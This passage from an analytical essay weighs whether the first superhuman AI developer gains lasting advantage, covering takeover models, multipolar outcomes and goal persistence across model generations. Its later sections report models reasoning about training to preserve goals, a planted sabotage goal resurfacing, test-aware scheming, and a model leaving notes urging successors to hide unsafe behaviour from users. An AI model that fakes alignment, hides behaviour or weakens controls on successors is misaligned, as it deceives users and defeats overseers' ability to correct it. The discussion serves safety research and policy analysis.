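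People can't choose which row of the table is true, but they can affect how closely other developers follow the leader. Yudkowsky's first example requires the leading AI project to be so far ahead that no other reaches the threshold in time. That wasn't so in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within weeks of one another.

The table also shows a problem with capability limits. Yudkowsky argued that systems which deliberately stay below a fixed level don't change the outcome if they can't defeat or prevent systems that exceed it. OpenAI's proposed limit would therefore work only if everyone complied or if the limited systems were strong enough to help people stop the others.

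### How much early influence is worth

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) takes the same view of what follows a mistake. An unfriendly superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences, so humanity would probably get only one chance. A simple formula shows how this affects the value of acting early. Let s be the probability that the first system is safe, and c the probability that people can correct or contain it if it isn't. The chance of a good outcome is then

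s + (1 − s)c.

Each percentage point added to s raises this chance by 1 − c points. Making the first system ten points more likely to be safe would raise this chance by one point if people could correct nine bad systems out of ten, and by ten points if they could correct none.

Changing which developer comes first improves safety less than making every developer's system safer, unless the developers differ a great deal. Suppose that one company's system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. An investor who raises the first company's chance of winning by 20 percentage points raises the chance that the first superhuman system is safe by only two points, and there would be no gain if the two systems were equally safe. A rule that makes both systems five points more likely to be safe does more, and its sponsors don't have to know which company is more careful.

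Reaching the threshold first could still change who holds power. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by a misaligned AI and takeover by the people who control a superintelligence as separate risks. An institution that backed a careful company with an unaccountable leader might reduce the first risk but increase the second.

### From a lead to a decisive advantage

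The owner of the first superhuman system would not automatically dominate everyone else. To do so, it would need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. The argument that the first superhuman system would give its owner this advantage has four links:

1. *Lead.* One developer or country has better AI than its rivals.
2. *Speed.* The lead grows, or at least lasts, long enough for its owner to use it.
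3. *Conversion.* The owner turns better AI into weapons, wealth or political power.
4. *No effective response.* Rivals fail to catch up, steal the system, sabotage it or deter its owner.

A decisive advantage requires all four links to hold. If each had a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of a decisive advantage would be about 24%.

Hendrycks and colleagues make the case for the third link. They see superintelligence more as a way to speed up all military invention than as a weapon. They describe two degrees of superiority it might bring. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a country subdue opponents that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. It might come from a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure, or from new kinds of drone. A "strategic monopoly" would remove nuclear deterrence as well, for instance by revealing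 where every submarine and mobile missile launcher is, or by shooting down any missiles fired in return. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, who imagines robot factories making thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a country with the only superintelligence might be as overwhelming to other countries as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. Superior technology only partly explains that conquest, since Cortés also had thousands of indigenous allies and smallpox killed many of his opponents.

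The essay *how to make the future better* considers how a country or company might use a temporary technological lead to outgrow every rival permanently without fighting, by claiming unowned resources in the solar system. These resources could supply about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But the leader would first have to build a great deal of equipment in space, and its rivals could see much of the construction.

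### Why a lead might not be enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question all four links. They doubt that a system one step ahead of its rival would dominate it. Very advanced AI could probably overwhelm a country that had only today's models, but the leader might need to be at, say, level 30 to dominate a rival at level 15.

The speed of progress determines how long a head start that requires. If each level were one doubling of software, an arbitrary choice, 15 levels would take almost four years at one doubling every three months, or about five and a half months at one every eleven days. At the faster rate, a three-month lead after automation would equal eight levels, roughly half the number needed. American developers' estimated lead of six to seven months over Chinese ones would be enough, but the few weeks between the leading American companies would not.

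Turning AI advances into military power could take longer than the research itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who looked at earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it rather unlikely that countries would quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. Military strength depends on having large numbers of important weapons, and robotics has progressed too slowly for AI to mass-produce them soon. This is a good argument against the missile shield but a weaker one against the cyberweapon, which doesn't need factories. The leader might also use a cyberweapon to delay rivals while it builds its other weapons.

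Rivals can respond by stealing the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level cybersecurity scale on which only the top level would stop the highest-priority operations of the best-resourced states. They place AI companies at level two or three and think reaching level four or five would take more than a few months. A country with too few chips to gain much from theft could still slow the leader through sabotage.

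Their most important objection is that the owner may lose control of the system. An intelligence explosion is the most likely way for a small lead to become a huge one, but it also leaves people less time to check each new system. If the owner loses control, no human actor has the decisive advantage, however far ahead the system is. *The three main doctrines* identifies this as the point on which people who fear domination by the winner disagree with people who fear extinction, since both groups expect extremely powerful AI but only the first expects its owner to stay in control.

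Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not consider any of this conclusive, because AI might improve its owner's defences against hackers and saboteurs, and rivals might hesitate to attack. Their objections apply most strongly to a company or country that expects a lead of a few weeks to bring lasting power. A six-month lead that persisted through the automation of research would be harder to dismiss.

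### One dominant system or several

Even if human owners lost control, the first system might have to share the world with others. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, model a first AI that seeks power and attacks any potential rival as soon as it can. The second AI survives only if it has a defence ready by then. Write A for the time needed to prepare an attack, D for the time needed to prepare a defence, and L for the second AI's lag behind the first. A single system ends up dominant if

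A < L + D.

The model assumes that both AIs take the same time to become capable of attack or defence, so this time cancels out. A slower takeoff would therefore help the second AI only if it also changed one of the other three quantities.

In the model, the attacker has the advantage because the defender has to make up for its lag as well as prepare. If an attack takes 60 days to prepare and a defence takes 20, a lag of more than 40 days leaves one dominant system. With these timings, a rival could survive if it were a few weeks behind, but not six months.

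Rules and investments that change how far apart developers are could change how many superhuman systems survive. If the United States merged its leading companies into one national project, it would remove the first system's closest competitors, and the nearest rival might be a Chinese system months behind. Controls that widened that gap would make a single dominant system even more likely.

Nobody can yet measure attack and defence times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also show how to work from rough guesses. In the model, one system is certain to dominate if the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time. In their example, a person who expects a lag of months and attacks that take days puts the probability of one dominant system at 92% or more. With guesses of about 30 days for attacks, 3 days for defences and about 15 days for the lag, the probability falls to 0.3%.

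Research on cybersecurity suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, the attacker has a 99% chance of finding one that the defender hasn't fixed. A defender with enough resources to find nearly all of them could reverse that advantage. Funding for defensive security might therefore help several AI systems survive, even if it had no effect on which became superhuman first.

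Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that several systems would be safer for people than one. If each system has a 10% chance of having goals aligned with humanity's, there is a 90% chance that a single system's goals would not be aligned, but in a large population about a tenth of the systems would be on humanity's side. People might also survive as members of a coalition, as small countries do. The main danger is a long war between the systems in which humans are civilian casualties.

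This conclusion depends on how much good or harm a few systems can do. In Yudkowsky's table, ten independent systems have a 65% chance of including at least one that is aligned, but they almost certainly include at least one that isn't. Ten systems are better than one if a few friendly systems can protect people, and worse if one hostile system can destroy them. The systems may also not be independent, because developers that use similar training methods, or train on one another's outputs, could give all ten the same flaw.

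### Whether goals survive self-improvement

The first-mover effect gives the first system's makeup lasting importance, but that system would soon build a better one. If the successor had different goals, the care people put into the first system might be wasted.

There is reason to expect a system's goals to persist in its successors. A system that understands its situation can see that a successor with other goals would be less likely to achieve what it wants, so it has a motive to pass its own goals on. But it may not be able to. Developers usually train a new large model from scratch, and the old model's values carry over only if somebody transfers them through data, training tasks or instructions. A system that designed its successor would face much the same problem of instilling goals that its human makers faced, though it might be better at solving it.

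At least one current model sometimes reasons about how training will change it. Axel Højmark and Ezra Newman of Apollo Research, which tests AI for deceptive behaviour, noticed this in transcripts from standard tests of Zhipu's GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026), they report that the model occasionally considers whether training will reinforce what it is about to do. In some cases it reasons that one bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, and takes this into account when deciding how to act. They had not tried to provoke such reasoning, and the test environments did not mention training or future models. Their best guess is that the reasoning grew out of the model's efforts during reinforcement learning to work out what would earn a reward.

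GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training ended. The transcripts show that a model can reason this way without being prompted to. But they come from tests of a finished model, so they don't establish that such reasoning has preserved any goal through training. Højmark and Newman therefore want researchers to look for it during training.

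Even during training, such behaviour could be hard to interpret. Suppose a model believes one answer is right but can tell that training rewards another. It might give the rewarded answer to keep training from changing its goals, including its honesty. A model that simply wanted the reward would give the same answer, so the answer alone would not reveal the motive. The first model would also be protecting its honesty by giving an answer it didn't believe, so even a good goal might change as the model tried to preserve it.

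Experiments that deliberately changed a model's goals give mixed results on whether such changes last. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo, researchers gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical GPT-5. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*, later safety training suppressed the goal, but carefully chosen prompts brought it back. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to be safe, but further training for performance alone made it more deceptive again.

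OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that, in ordinary tests, the same safety training reduced covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, from 13% to 0.4% in the model o3. But OpenAI warns that models may have behaved better partly because they could tell they were being tested. If so, a developer could believe it had given the first superhuman system good goals when it had only taught the system to pass tests. These experiments followed single models through further training, so they are only indirect evidence about what one generation passes to the next.

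A more direct way for one generation of models to influence the next has already appeared. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, during training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. A habit could spread this way even if the developer trained each new model from scratch, as long as the new model read the old one's notes.

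A small risk of goals changing between versions would add up quickly if AI improved fast. A developer that produced a new version every eleven days would go through about 32 in a year. If each version had a 95% chance of keeping its predecessor's goals, the original goals would have a 19% chance of lasting the year. At 99.5% per version, the chance would be 85%. This assumes that nobody notices a change and reverses it, so careful checks between versions could greatly improve these odds.

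Choosing the first developer matters less if AI systems' goals drift. In the earlier example, one company's system was ten percentage points more likely to be safe than its rival's. If the original goals had a 19% chance of lasting, and later goals did not depend on who had built the first system, that advantage would shrink to about two points. The winning company might still keep its chips, wealth and head start, so which company won could matter long after its system's original goals had stopped mattering. But a company's aims can also change if it gets a new leader or a government takes it over.

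An institution that wanted a lasting influence on AI's goals would have to check the first system's successors as well as the first system. OpenAI plans a trial in which six Apollo researchers will work inside the company and look, among other things, for attempts by models to weaken the controls on their future versions. The researchers will be able to see training results and question unfinished models, but only for the models and periods OpenAI has agreed to, and it can limit the evidence they publish.
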